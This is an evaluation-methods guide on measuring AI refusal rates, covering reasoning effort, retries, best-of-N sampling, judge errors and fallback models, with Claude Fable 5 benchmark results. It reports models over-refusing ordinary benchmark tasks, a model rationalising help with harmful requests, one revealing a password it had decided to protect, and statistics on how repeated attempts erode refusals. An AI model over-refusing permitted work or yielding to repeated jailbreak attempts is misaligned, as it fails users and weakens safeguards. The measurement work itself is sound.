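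When several test prompts have to share a session, the evaluator should randomise their order separately for each session and give every model the same set of orders. With a fixed order, the effect of a prompt can't be separated from the effect of its position. If the harmful prompts always come last, they always follow a longer history. This can matter a lot, since Llama-3.3-70B's safety rate differed by 38 points between the first request and the twenty-first. Randomising spreads position effects over all the prompts but doesn't remove them, so the result is an average over positions. The evaluator should also treat prompts from the same session as a cluster when calculating the error.

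For every call, the log should contain:

- the session, task and call number
- the context length in tokens and as a share of the window
- the number of earlier tasks, model refusals and provider blocks still in the context
- the number of compactions so far, with the text of the latest summary
- any reset, and what it removed

An evaluator can use this information to compare refusal rates at similar context lengths, even if the sessions proceeded differently. This comparison is weaker than a replay because long contexts usually come from harder or more unusual tasks, and the task itself could have caused the refusals.

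### Clean sessions or realistic ones

Clean sessions make it much easier to find the cause of a difference in refusal rates, because both models get the same input and a block on one task can't spread to others. They also take few resources to run, and another team can repeat the test without rebuilding weeks of work. They should be the default for comparing models or checking whether a new version refuses more than the old one.

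But an agent in use rarely starts every task with an empty context. Sun and colleagues' results suggest that some agents behave more safely after a few ordinary tasks than clean tests indicate, while *BLINDSPOT* shows that behavior can become less safe over a session under adversarial pressure. GPT-4o carried out the prohibited action in 5% of adversarial sessions limited to one turn and in 22% at full length. Some of that rise came from the simulated user adapting to the agent's replies, since the full-length rate was 11% when it couldn't see them. A test of over-refusal in everyday use needs sessions of realistic length as well as the product's own harness.

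The two kinds of test work best together. An evaluator could run 100 prompts in clean sessions, run the same prompts after recorded histories, and average the per-prompt differences. The histories need to vary, because if all 100 prompts follow the same recording, the result may apply only to that recording. Twenty recordings with five prompts each would be a better use of the same budget, with standard errors clustered by recording. At five attempts per prompt and 100,000 tokens of history, the runs with histories would send 50 million input tokens per model, compared with perhaps a few million for the clean runs. If that is too expensive, shortening the histories or making fewer attempts is better than using fewer recordings.

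## Setting and reporting reasoning effort

Given the same context, one model may reason for a few hundred tokens before it answers and another for tens of thousands. The provider's effort setting influences this amount. More reasoning can raise or lower the refusal rate, and the setting's names and defaults differ between models, so evaluators need to choose the setting deliberately and report it with the refusal rate.

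### What the setting changes

Anthropic's developer documentation page *Effort* describes the setting as a signal to the model, not a strict token budget. At a low level, Claude still thinks about hard problems, but less than at a higher level. The setting affects everything the model writes, including tool calls, which are fewer and shorter at low effort. According to Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*, it also affects how many files the model reads, how much it verifies and how far it gets through a task before checking in with the user. At low effort, Claude is more likely to ask for context than to work something out.

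Reasoning effort can change a refusal rate without changing how cautious the model is. An agent that reads fewer files may accept BioSecBench-Refusal's concealed-toxin task because it never inspected the attached sequence. A judge may also mistake a request for more context for a deflection and count it as an indirect refusal.

The effort level can also determine whether the model reasons at all. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* explains that Claude may skip thinking on simple requests at low and medium effort, almost always thinks at high, and always thinks at the two levels above that. Many refusal benchmarks consist of one-sentence prompts, so a low-effort run on one of them may mix replies written with and without reasoning. The evaluator should log whether the model reasoned before each reply.

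### Names and defaults

Claude models use up to five levels: low, medium, high, xhigh and max. OpenAI uses the same names and adds "none" and "minimal" for some models. These are the settings and defaults that the two companies list for several current models:

| Model | Accepted settings | Default through the API |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | low to max | high |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | low to max | medium |
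| Claude Opus 5 | low to max | high |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | low to max | high |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | low to max | medium |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | low to max | medium |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | none, then low to max | medium |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none, then low to max | medium |

If a script doesn't set the reasoning effort, updating the model name can change it. The default is one level lower on Opus 5.5 than on Opus 5. The change was bigger in an earlier generation of OpenAI models. According to Microsoft's *ReasoningEffort type*, a reference page for programmers, GPT-5.1 defaulted to no reasoning, while the models before it defaulted to medium (except GPT-5 Pro, which only supported high). Comparing GPT-5 with GPT-5.1 at their defaults therefore meant comparing a model that reasoned with one that didn't.

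The default can also depend on the harness. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Sol* gives medium as the model's API default, but *RT-SAFE* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same model defaults to low in Codex CLI. "Provider default" is therefore an incomplete description unless the report also names the product.

The safest practice is to set the effort explicitly in every request and log the value for each call, partly because several Claude models let the harness change the effort partway through a conversation. Even then, the same effort level may produce different amounts of thinking in two versions of a model. Anthropic says it calibrated Sonnet 5.5's levels differently from Sonnet 5's, for example.

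Two related OpenAI settings belong in the log. GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 models have a "pro" mode, in which the model does more work at any given effort level. GPT-5.6 models also reuse their reasoning from earlier turns of a conversation by default, unlike earlier models. Changing the effort in a session test may therefore also change what the model reads at the next turn.

### The same label at different providers

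RT-SAFE gives a good picture of how little the labels have in common. Xu and colleagues had eight models steer an agent through a simulated city, with three effort levels for each model. They measured collisions, so their results don't show which models refuse more. But they also recorded how many seconds each model took per decision:

| Model | Low | Medium | High | Xhigh | Max | Default in this test |
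|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 6.4 | 7.7 | – | – | 14.6 | medium |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 10.2 | 9.3 | – | – | 13.0 | low |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.8 | – | 5.8 | – | 51.9 | high |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.5 | – | 5.2 | – | 24.2 | high |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5.4 | 12.6 | 36.7 | – | – | medium |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash Vision | 33.8 | – | 42.8 | – | 66.4 | high |
| Inkling | 7.9 | – | 31.2 | – | 49.8 | high |
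| Grok 4.6 | 10.4 | – | 38.2 | 53.1 | – | high |

At high effort, the times range from 5.2 seconds for Sonnet 5 to 42.8 seconds for the DeepSeek model, which took longer at low effort than Sonnet did at max effort. Going from the default to max made Fable 5.1 take about nine times as long and Astra about twice as long. These times include delays in the service that runs each model, so they are only a rough guide to how much the models reasoned. The delays may also explain why Sol was slightly slower at low than at medium.

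Xu and colleagues call the middle setting they tested "Medium", although the providers of five of the eight models call it "high". They state that their labels are positions on each model's own scale, not equal reasoning budgets across providers. The same warning applies to any refusal test that runs every model "at medium".

Raising effort from low to max also changed the average number of decisions per route, which fell from 113.6 to 51.6 for Fable 5.1 but rose from 48.9 to 73.2 for Astra. If coding or research agents behave similarly, higher effort could lower or raise their exposure to blocks on individual calls.

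### Why more reasoning could raise or lower refusals

A model that reasons for longer has more chance to notice a hidden hazard or apply its developer's policy. OpenAI trained its open model GPT-OSS-20B to reason about safety policies before it answers. Prompting a model to think about risk may have a similar effect. GPT-5.5 refused far more of the biology tasks that reached it when Wintermute and colleagues asked it to judge them.

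Longer reasoning gives a model more chance to find an excuse for helping with a harmful request, for example by treating it as a question about history. It may also help the model realise that an alarming request is harmless. Both effects lower the refusal rate, although the first is a failure and the second an improvement.

The effects of effort on harmful and harmless prompts can also cancel out in the overall refusal rate. Suppose a test has 50 prompts of each kind. At low effort, a model refuses 40 of the harmful ones and 15 of the harmless ones. At high effort, it refuses 45 and 10. The overall rate is 55% both times, but Youden's *J* rises from 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 to 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. An evaluator who looked only at the overall rate would conclude that effort made no difference. Every effort test therefore needs both kinds of prompt, with a separate refusal rate for each.

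### The evidence on reasoning and refusal

The best evidence that reasoning affects refusals comes from *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025). The researchers gave four open models 1,946 harmful and borderline prompts. For each prompt, each model wrote five separate reasoning traces and then five answers from each trace. A grader scored the answers from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full compliance.

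The scores varied much less among answers from one reasoning trace than among all the answers to a prompt. For GPT-OSS-20B, the average standard deviation within a trace was 0.003. Repeated attempts must therefore include fresh reasoning each time, because five answers drawn from one saved trace would nearly always agree and would make the model look far more consistent than it is.

Yamaguchi and colleagues also examined when in the reasoning the outcome was settled. They chose prompts for which different traces led to different outcomes, cut the traces after each sentence and let the model continue. For a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained on that larger model's outputs), the first sentence often determined the outcome. On a request about identity theft, an opening in which the model was "trying to figure out" how someone might do it led to an average compliance score of 0.98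 over 15 continuations, while an opening in which "someone is asking me" how to do it led to a score of 0.

If a model's first sentence settles the outcome, adding many more sentences shouldn't change it much. For GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome was settled more gradually, so effort could matter more. These are only inferences, because the experiments compared different traces rather than longer traces with shorter ones.

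In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) varied the length of the reasoning. They trained a simple classifier to predict from a model's internal activity whether it would refuse, and applied it at every point in the reasoning. In models with weak safety training, the predicted chance of refusal rose and levelled off as the model worked through a harmful request, then dropped sharply in the last few tokens before the answer. When they cut the reasoning short and forced these models to answer, the drop was smaller and the models refused more often. Models with better safety training showed little or no drop.

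This supports the idea that more reasoning can lead to more harmful help, at least in poorly aligned models, but it may overstate the effect. Yin and colleagues define the refusal rate on harmful prompts as 1 minus the share of harmful answers, so a confused or useless answer counts as a refusal. Interrupting a model's reasoning could well produce more such answers. Interrupting the model also differs from using a low effort setting, which lets it finish a short line of reasoning.

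In mid-2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models with some external safeguards switched off (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, 2025). OpenAI (2025) reports that Claude models did better without reasoning than with it in one jailbreak scenario. This appears, from the detailed results, to be a test in which the model acted as a maths tutor and had to withhold the answer from a pushy student. Claude Sonnet 4 without reasoning did much better on it than Claude Opus 4 with reasoning.

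Those are two different models, so the gap could come from other differences between them instead of the reasoning. Withholding a maths answer is also a test of following instructions, and is weak evidence of whether a model will refuse to help with a crime.

The exercise's other jailbreak test, which used 60 prohibited questions in about 20 variations each, gave the opposite result. The reasoning models from both companies resisted better than GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which don't reason. Here too, the models differ in ways other than reasoning. OpenAI also found that its automatic grader often misclassified polite or indirect refusals as compliance. If longer reasoning makes refusals more nuanced, such a grader would count fewer refusals at high effort even if the model refused just as often.

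One of OpenAI's examples supports Yin and colleagues' finding that recognising a harmful request doesn't guarantee a refusal. In a test where Opus 4 had to protect a password, it identified the attack in its reasoning and concluded that it shouldn't cooperate, but revealed the password in its answer.

The evidence is thin and mixed. Reasoning clearly affects refusals in small open models, and cutting it short made some of the less safe ones refuse more. But none of these three studies measures how refusals change across the effort levels of a current commercial model on the same prompts, and the UK AI Security Institute saw no clear pattern across reasoning modes. The evidence therefore doesn't support adjusting a published refusal rate by assuming that more effort raises or lowers refusals.

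### Blocks on the first call

A filter that acts before the model starts can read only the context, which is identical at every effort level on the first call. Its block rate on that call should therefore be the same at every level, apart from chance. Suppose a filter blocks 15 of 100 prompts, and the model refuses 10 of the other 85 at low effort and 20 at high:

| Effort | Provider blocks | Model refusals | Total refusal rate | Model's rate on prompts that reached it |
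|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 15 | 10 | 25% | 11.8% |
| High | 15 | 20 | 35% | 23.5% |

The total rises by 40%, although the model's own refusal rate doubles. When most refusals come from the filter, a large effect of reasoning effort on the model's own refusals can be hard to see in the total.

The first-call block rate is also a useful check on the test. If it differs between effort levels by more than chance would explain, something other than effort has probably changed. The provider may have updated its filter between runs, or the harness may send a different system prompt at each level.

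This reasoning doesn't apply to filters that read the model's output, because more effort can produce more text to check. It also doesn't apply to later calls in an agent task, because a high-effort agent may have opened more files by then, and the filter reads their contents along with the rest of the context.

### Runs that hit the output limit

Both companies count reasoning towards the output limit, so at high effort a model can reach the limit before it starts its answer. OpenAI then returns a response with the status `incomplete`. A content filter can cause the same status, so the script has to check the accompanying reason before it labels the run as truncated or blocked.

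Suppose an evaluator runs 100 prompts at high effort. The model refuses 20, and another 6 runs hit the output limit without an answer. The refusal rate depends on what the evaluator does with those 6:

| Treatment of the 6 runs | Calculation | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as non-refusals | 20 / 100 | 20% |
| Count them as refusals | 26 / 100 | 26% |
| Leave them out | 20 / 94 | 21.3% |

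Suppose the same model refuses 22 of the 100 prompts at low effort, with no truncated runs. High effort seems to lower the refusal rate by 2 points, raise it by 4 or leave it almost unchanged, depending on how truncated runs are counted. Truncation is most common at the highest effort levels, so it can easily create a false effect of effort or hide a real one.

Yamaguchi and colleagues excluded the small share of traces that hit their limit. These traces may not be missing at random, because a model's reasoning may be longest on borderline requests, where the outcome is most uncertain.

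The best remedy is to raise the limit and repeat all 100 runs. Repeating only the 6 truncated runs would under-represent what the model does after thinking for a long time, because some of the new attempts may be short. If a full repeat is too expensive, the report should give the number of truncated runs and the range from 20% to 26%.

The token limit should be the same at every effort level and high enough that almost no runs reach it. A pilot at the highest level can show how high that is. OpenAI recommends reserving at least 25,000 tokens at first. Anthropic suggests starting at 64,000 for Opus 5 at xhigh or max, and 128,000 for agentic coding with Sonnet 5.5. A harness written for older chat models may allow far less. Larsen's limit of 512 tokens, for example, would cut off many reasoning models before they wrote any visible text.

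### Sweeping the effort levels

To find out how effort affects a model's refusals, an evaluator runs the same prompts at every level the model supports, keeping the context, tools, judge, output limit and retry policy fixed. Each pass should include all the levels in random order, so that a filter update affects them equally. With five levels, 100 prompts and five attempts per prompt at each level, this takes 2,500 attempts per model. Testing only the lowest, default and highest levels reduces the total to 1,500.

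Testing only two effort levels is rarely enough to show how effort affects a model's behavior. In RT-SAFE, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 36.8 collisions per route at low effort, 28.2 at medium and 31.5 at max. Testing only low and max would have shown fewer collisions at higher effort, while testing only medium and max would have shown more. Refusal rates could also change direction as effort increases.

Because every effort level gets the same prompts, the evaluator should calculate the difference between levels on each prompt and then average those differences, as in a comparison of two models. The published curve should show refusal rates for harmful and harmless prompts separately, with error bars, along with provider blocks, truncated runs and the average number of tokens at each level. OpenAI reports the number of reasoning tokens with each response, so an evaluator can log it even though the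 reasoning is hidden.

### Choosing a level for the claim

The published curve still leaves the question of which point to quote. In this invented example, medium is the default for both models:

| Effort | Model A: tokens per run | Model A: refusal rate | Model B: tokens per run | Model B: refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1,000 | 30% | 3,000 | 24% |
| Medium | 3,000 | 26% | 9,000 | 27% |
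| High | 8,000 | 22% | 25,000 | 29% |

At their default effort settings, the models' refusal rates are one point apart. At the highest setting, B's rate is 7 points higher than A's, but at 3,000 tokens per run it is 2 points lower. All three comparisons are correct, but they measure different things.

For a claim about everyday use, the natural choice is the provider's default reasoning effort in the product people actually use. For GPT-5.6 Sol, that can be low or medium, depending on the harness.

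The highest effort setting suits a claim about what a model can do at full strength, though it doesn't always produce the best scores. Anthropic says that most of Fable 5.2's capability gain is already present at the high setting, and that gains above that are uneven. A capability evaluator should check the scores at several levels before assuming that max is best.

A claim about safeguards should be based on the reasoning effort level at which the system refuses harmful requests least often, but picking the lowest of several noisy refusal rates makes the system look worse than it is. If the true rate is 80% at each of five effort levels, and each measured rate has a standard deviation of 2 points, the lowest of the five will average about 77.7%. Measuring the chosen level again with new attempts removes this bias.

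Matched token spend is the fairest basis for comparing how two models behave with similar amounts of reasoning. The levels rarely line up exactly, so the evaluator may have to estimate a rate between two of them. If a model has refusal rates *R*₁ at *t*₁ tokens and *R*₂ at *t*₂ tokens, a simple estimate for *t* tokens is

*R*(*t*) = *R*₁ + (*R*₂ − *R*₁) × ln(*t*/*t*₁) / ln(*t*₂/*t*₁)

At 8,000 tokens, the formula gives 24 + 3 × ln(8,000/3,000) / ln(9,000/3,000), or 26.7%, for model B. Model A's rate at 8,000 tokens is 22%, so the gap is 4.7 points. The formula assumes that each doubling of tokens between two measured levels changes the rate by the same number of points, and it shouldn't be used outside the measured range.

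Refusals distort average token counts because they tend to be short. Suppose two models each use 10,000 tokens on an answer and 500 on a refusal. The one that refuses 10% of prompts averages 9,050 tokens, and the one that refuses half averages 5,250. To match these averages, the evaluator would have to give the second model a higher effort level. It's better to match the models by their token use on a separate set of ordinary tasks that neither refuses.

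Token counts are also only roughly comparable between providers, since each splits text into tokens differently. Matching by cost avoids that problem and suits a buyer with a fixed budget, but the match changes whenever a provider changes its prices. Matching by time is even less reliable, because response times depend on how busy the servers are.

Whichever basis the evaluator picks, the refusal rate should be published with a line of settings that another team could copy, such as "GPT-5.6 Sol through the API, effort set to medium, standard mode, output limit 64,000 tokens, 100 prompts with five attempts each, average of 2,900 output tokens on the matching tasks, 2 of 500 runs truncated."

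## Handling retries and fallback models

Two teams using the same model, prompts and effort setting could publish different refusal rates if one harness records a refusal as the final result and the other retries the request. A fallback can also put a second model's answer into the first model's results. Evaluators therefore need logs that distinguish first attempts, retries and fallback answers.

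### Four kinds of resend

| Resend | What changes | What it does to the count |
|---|---|---|
| After a network error | Nothing, and the first request produced no verdict | The new attempt replaces the missing one, so the expected refusal rate stays the same |
| Identical request after a refusal | Only the random draw | Fewer tasks end in a refusal, although the first refusal still happened |
| New wording or context after a refusal | What the model reads | The result belongs to a different request |
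| Same request to another model | The model | The tested model has refused, and any answer belongs to the fallback model |

Network errors are easy to handle if the harness can recognise them. A harness that resends requests only after errors won't retry requests that Anthropic blocks, but it might retry those that OpenAI blocks without anyone noticing, because OpenAI's blocks can arrive as errors. The same code would then apply a different retry policy to each provider.

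Resending the same request after a model refusal produces a new sample with the same probability of refusal. After a provider block, resending it usually doesn't help unless the harness resets the context, as Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) warn in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, a guide for developers who use Anthropic's API.

A reworded request has its own refusal probability. Suppose a harness changes "kill the process" to "stop the process" after a refusal, and the model then answers. This shows that the model accepts the second wording, but it doesn't cancel the refusal of the first. To compare the wordings, the evaluator has to send the model both versions of every prompt. Rewording only the refused prompts would miss those that the model refuses only in the new wording.

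Retries can also multiply. If an evaluation framework allows three attempts at a task, and the agent harness inside it allows three attempts at each call, one call could be sent nine times. The retry setting may be hard to find in a framework such as Inspect or in a custom harness, but an evaluator can test the installed version by connecting it to a dummy server that always returns a refusal and counting the requests that arrive. Repeating the test with a timeout, and with a block that looks like an error, shows whether the software retries in those cases too.

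### Retries on the 100-prompt set

In the earlier 100-prompt example, model A always refuses 70 prompts, refuses 20 half the time and never refuses the other 10. If prompt *i* has refusal probability *pᵢ* and each attempt is independent, the model refuses it *k* times in a row with probability *pᵢᵏ*. The expected shares of the *n* prompts are

refused in all *k* attempts = (1/*n*) Σᵢ *pᵢᵏ*

refused at least once in *k* attempts = 1 − (1/*n*) Σᵢ (1 − *pᵢ*)*ᵏ*

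With up to three attempts per prompt, the same model has at least four possible refusal rates:

| What the evaluator counts | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts refused on the first attempt | (70 + 20 × ½) / 100 | 80% |
| Prompts refused in all three attempts | (70 + 20 × ⅛) / 100 | 72.5% |
| Prompts refused at least once in three attempts | (70 + 20 × ⅞) / 100 | 87.5% |
| Refused calls as a share of all calls, stopping at the first answer | 227.5 / 255 | 89.2% |

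The 72.5% is the end-of-task refusal rate for a harness that makes up to three attempts and stops at the first answer. The 89.2% is the refusal rate across all calls in the same runs. It is higher because prompts that the model always refuses use three calls each, while those it answers immediately use one. Pooling all the calls in a log with retries therefore overstates how often the model refuses.

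To work out the effect of retries, an evaluator needs the results for each prompt, not just the average refusal rate. Using the 80% average, the chance of three refusals would be 0.8³, or 51.2%, which would be right if every prompt had an 80% refusal probability. Here, 70 prompts have a probability of 100%, and no number of retries will get an answer to them.

Retries can also change which model refuses more. Suppose model B always refuses 74 of the prompts and never refuses the rest:

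| Attempts allowed | Model A, end-of-task rate | Model B, end-of-task rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 74% |
| 2 | 75% | 74% |
| 3 | 72.5% | 74% |
| 10 | 70.0% | 74% |

Model A refuses more often than model B with one or two attempts, but less often with three or more. These are expected rates, and in a single run with three attempts, A's rate would be below B's only about 77% of the time. But the reversal is a real difference in behaviour, because A's refusals are partly random and B's aren't. Real tests show such reversals too. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared two sets of harmful requests to GPT-4.1-mini, prepared in different ways. One set got fewer harmful answers than the other with one attempt per request, but more with 15.

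An evaluator doesn't have to choose a retry limit before the test. It is better to run every prompt a fixed number of times, say *m*, with no retries in the harness, and calculate the effect of retries afterwards. If the model refused a prompt *r* times, the chance that *k* attempts picked at random from the *m* are all refusals is

C(*r*, *k*) / C(*m*, *k*)

where C(*r*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *r*. With four refusals in five attempts, the estimate for three attempts is 4/10, or 40%. Averaging these estimates over all prompts gives an unbiased end-of-task rate. Cubing each prompt's measured rate is biased. For a prompt that the model refuses half the time, the cubed rate from five attempts would average 20%, although the true chance of three refusals is 12.5%.

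This method applies only when the attempts are independent and start from the same clean context. If the harness leaves the first refusal in the conversation, the second attempt has a different context, so the evaluator has to measure refusals by running the actual retry policy.

### Estimating the effect of many attempts

The formula above can't be used to estimate what would happen with 100 attempts per prompt from data on only five. A claim about safeguards may need such an estimate, since a determined user can keep asking. Feng and colleagues make the estimate by assuming that the probability of getting an answer varies across prompts according to a beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. The number of answers to each prompt in a fixed number of attempts then follows a beta-binomial distribution. The evaluator finds the α and β that make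 the observed counts most likely.

The expected share of prompts that the model refuses in all *N* attempts is then

*R*(*N*) = [Γ(α + β) Γ(β + *N*)] / [Γ(β) Γ(α + β + *N*)]

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. For large *N*, this is close to a constant times *N*^(−α), so a small α means that retries reduce refusals slowly. Feng and colleagues got their best results in most cases by starting from the rate measured at *m* attempts and using the fitted curve only for the decline after that:

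*R*(*N*) ≈ *R*(*m*) × (*m*/*N*)^α

With α = 0.4 and β = 4, for example, the model refuses 90.9% of prompts on the first attempt. The second column shows the error from treating every prompt as average:

| Attempts | Refused every time, beta-binomial | Refused every time, if all prompts were average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.9% | 90.9% |
| 10 | 59.3% | 38.6% |
| 100 | 26.4% | less than 0.01% |

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan et al., 2025) explains why the two columns differ so much. For any single prompt, the chance of getting no answer falls exponentially with the number of attempts. The average over all prompts can fall much more slowly, because a few prompts have only a tiny chance of being answered on each attempt and remain unanswered long after the others have been answered.

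In Feng and colleagues' tests, 100 attempts per prompt were enough to predict the share of harmful requests answered within 1,000 attempts, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points (the paper's introduction gives 1.25). A simpler baseline had an error of 12.04 points. The fitted α and β apply only to that set of prompts and that combination of request, model and judge, so changing any of these means fitting the curve again.

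The harder problem is that the forecast depends on prompts about which the data contain almost no information. Schaeffer and colleagues note that a test can't measure answer probabilities below 1 divided by the number of attempts. A prompt that the model answers 1% of the time has an 82% chance of getting no answer in 20 attempts, so it usually looks the same as one the model never answers. Over 300 attempts, the first prompt would have about a 95% chance of getting at least one answer, while the second would still get none.

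For the 100-prompt set, this kind of prediction becomes much too low as the number of attempts grows. A beta distribution with the same mean and variance (α = 1/11, β = 4/11) predicts a refusal rate of 72.2% after three attempts, very close to the true 72.5%. But it predicts 52.4% after 100 attempts and 42.5% after 1,000, while the true rate levels off at 70%. This happens because a beta distribution gives every prompt some chance of an answer, and 70 of these prompts have none. Starting from the measured rate at five attempts raises the prediction for 100 attempts to only 53.8%.

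An evaluator can partly check the curve by fitting it to the first five attempts, for instance, and comparing its prediction for 20 attempts with the observed result. Feng and colleagues' main result extrapolates tenfold, so a 200-fold forecast from five attempts to 1,000 has no comparable support.

### Missed refusals add up

A forecast also inherits the judge's mistakes, which add up over repeated attempts. If the judge misses 1% of refusals independently, and one answer is enough to count a prompt as answered, a prompt that the model always refuses has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%, chance of a false "answered" after 100 attempts. On the 100-prompt set, the effect on model A's rate is:

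| Attempts | False "answered" among always-refused prompts | True end-of-task rate | Measured end-of-task rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 80.0% | 79.2% |
| 3 | 3.0% | 72.5% | 70.3% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 70.0% | 63.3% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 70.0% | 25.6% |

The result would also be 25.6% if the judge were perfect and the model really answered those 70 prompts 1% of the time. Someone has to read the responses marked as answers, because the counts alone can't show whether the model sometimes answers or the judge sometimes mistakes refusals for answers. In this example, 100 attempts at each of the 70 prompts would produce about 70 refusals mislabeled as answers, few enough to read by hand.

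Mistaking answers for refusals inflates the "refused at least once" count. If a judge mislabels 2% of answers as refusals, a prompt that the model always answers has a 5.9% chance of appearing refused at least once in three attempts. A harness that stops at the first answer will also stop too early if its own detector misses a refusal, and rescoring the responses with a better judge can't supply the missing attempts.

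An experiment from October 2026 shows how much the judge can matter. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, a small open model from 2023. They sent each request 100 times with no change in wording, and counted it as answered if at least one response passed the check:

| Check | Requests counted as answered |
|---|---|
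| No listed refusal phrase in the response | 100% |
| Trained classifier | 80% |
| Model judge | 50% |
| Informal reading by a person | about 42% |

With a single attempt per request, all three automatic checks had given 0%. The phrase check's 100% means only that every request got at least one response without a standard refusal phrase. Some of these responses were incoherent text that contained words from the request.

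Judging errors could also explain the 50%. If the model judge scored all 100 responses to each request, wrongly counting 0.7% of refusals as answers would produce that figure without a single real answer. This is unlikely, because a person who informally read the cases counted as answered mostly agreed with the judge. But that person used their own criteria, and the researchers ran the experiment only once. The researchers recommend checking a judge on the whole procedure as well as on single responses, which is good advice for any test that keeps the best of many attempts.

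### How a fallback appears in the log

With a fallback model, the final response may not show that a refusal occurred. Bricken and colleagues describe how this works in Anthropic's API, where the developer lists a fallback model in each request. If the filter blocks the request, Anthropic's server sends it to the fallback model and returns that model's answer. The final response is marked as a refusal only if every model in the chain refuses.

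Suppose model A gets one attempt at each of the 100 prompts and model B is the fallback. If B refuses the 70 prompts that A always refuses and 4 of the uncertain ones, which A refuses half the time, the pair refuses (70 + 4 × ½) / 100, or 72%. Model A alone refuses 80%, so someone who counted only the final responses and attributed them to A would understate its refusal rate by 8 percentage points.

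When a fallback occurs, the response contains a marker, but later turns in the same conversation may go straight to the fallback model without a marker. If Opus 4.8 takes over at turn 5 of a 30-turn session, a script that looks for markers could find one fallback turn instead of 26. Bricken and colleagues advise developers to use the `usage.iterations` field, which lists each model that ran, rather than rely on the model named in the request.

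If the filter interrupts a streamed reply, the server keeps the partial text and the fallback model continues from there, so one answer can come from two models. In a session with several agents, only the agent whose request the filter blocked moves to the fallback model. The fallback model can have its own reasoning setting and output limit, and the log should record both.

Sometimes the fallback doesn't run. The developer has to request it in every call, and a harness that builds its retries or tool calls separately may leave out the request. If the fallback model is overloaded or has reached its rate limit, the API returns a refusal. When Fable 5 launched, the server-side version was unavailable through Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft Foundry. The same model could therefore have a different end-of-task rate depending on where the evaluator bought access.

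### The Claude Fable 5 scores

These details became important for benchmark scores when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Its filters covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities. Opus 4.8 answered the requests that the filters flagged, which Anthropic said happened in less than 5% of sessions on average. Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, was available only to a small group of approved organisations. Outside evaluators therefore couldn't measure the public model's abilities without the filters.

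*Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter *The Batch*, describes how evaluators dealt with this. In Anthropic's own apps, including Claude Code, the switch to Opus 4.8 was automatic. Through the API, the evaluator could enable the fallback or accept a refusal. Their choices led to these scores:

| Test | Fallback answers included | Refusals counted as failures | Only tasks Fable did itself |
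|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 64.9 | – | – |
| Vals Index | 75.14% | 74.92% | – |
| GPQA Diamond, run by Vals AI | 93.18% | 55.56% | – |
| Agents' Last Exam | 22.0% | – | 22.8% |

Before the model's release, Artificial Analysis (2026) tested it with the fallback enabled. Opus 4.8 took over in about 8% of tasks, mostly science questions. That is higher than Anthropic's 5%, but the two figures use different units, and ordinary sessions contain fewer graduate-level science questions than a benchmark does.

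On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, Fable scored 53%, with fallback to Opus 4.8 in 9% of tasks. Opus on its own scored more than 7 points lower. If Opus got about 45% of the fallback questions right, it added about 4 points to Fable's score, and Fable would still lead with 49% if refusals counted as failures. But if Opus got nearly all of them right, Fable would score only about 44% without them, and its lead could disappear.

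Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports that the model often refused requests through the API, especially biology and cybersecurity questions, and that the company enabled the fallback for this reason. Counting refusals as failures barely changed the company's overall index, but it moved Fable from second place to 94th on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

Assuming both scores come from the same runs, the 37.6-point gap on GPQA Diamond is the share of questions that Fable refused and Opus then answered correctly. If Opus got 93% of the refused questions right, Fable refused about 40% of the set and got about 93% of the rest right. The 55.56% score is therefore poor evidence about Fable's knowledge of science, although it accurately reflects what a user would get without the fallback.

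*Agents' Last Exam* (2026) tests agents on long professional tasks in 55 fields. According to *The Batch*, Fable refused about 35% of the tasks, sometimes partway through, and Claude Code recorded the switch to Opus in a separate log event. On the tasks Fable did alone, its pass rate was 22.8%, compared with 23.8% for GPT-5.5 and 15.8% for Opus 4.8. The pass rate on the tasks Opus took over was 17.6%. Across all tasks, Fable with fallback scored 22.0% and GPT-5.5 scored 24.0%.

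These figures aren't quite consistent. If 35% of the tasks fell back to Opus, the combined pass rate should be 0.65 × 22.8 + 0.35 × 17.6, or 21.0%. A combined rate of 22.0% implies that only about 15% did. The evaluators may have counted refused tasks and diverted tasks differently, or used different sets of tasks. They could have resolved this by publishing the number of tasks behind each rate.

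Scores with fallback can also go out of date quickly, so they should be reported with a date as well as a model name. Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 soon after its release and later restored it with additional safeguards. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) reports that in June Fable scored 65.5% on a software engineering benchmark and Opus 4.8 scored 45.3%. When Mercor repeated the test after the re-release, Fable scored 54.8%. Nearly all of the loss came from tasks that involved diagnosing faults from monitoring data, where the score dropped from 69.7% to 50.3%. Fable's score on a separate benchmark of office work hardly changed.

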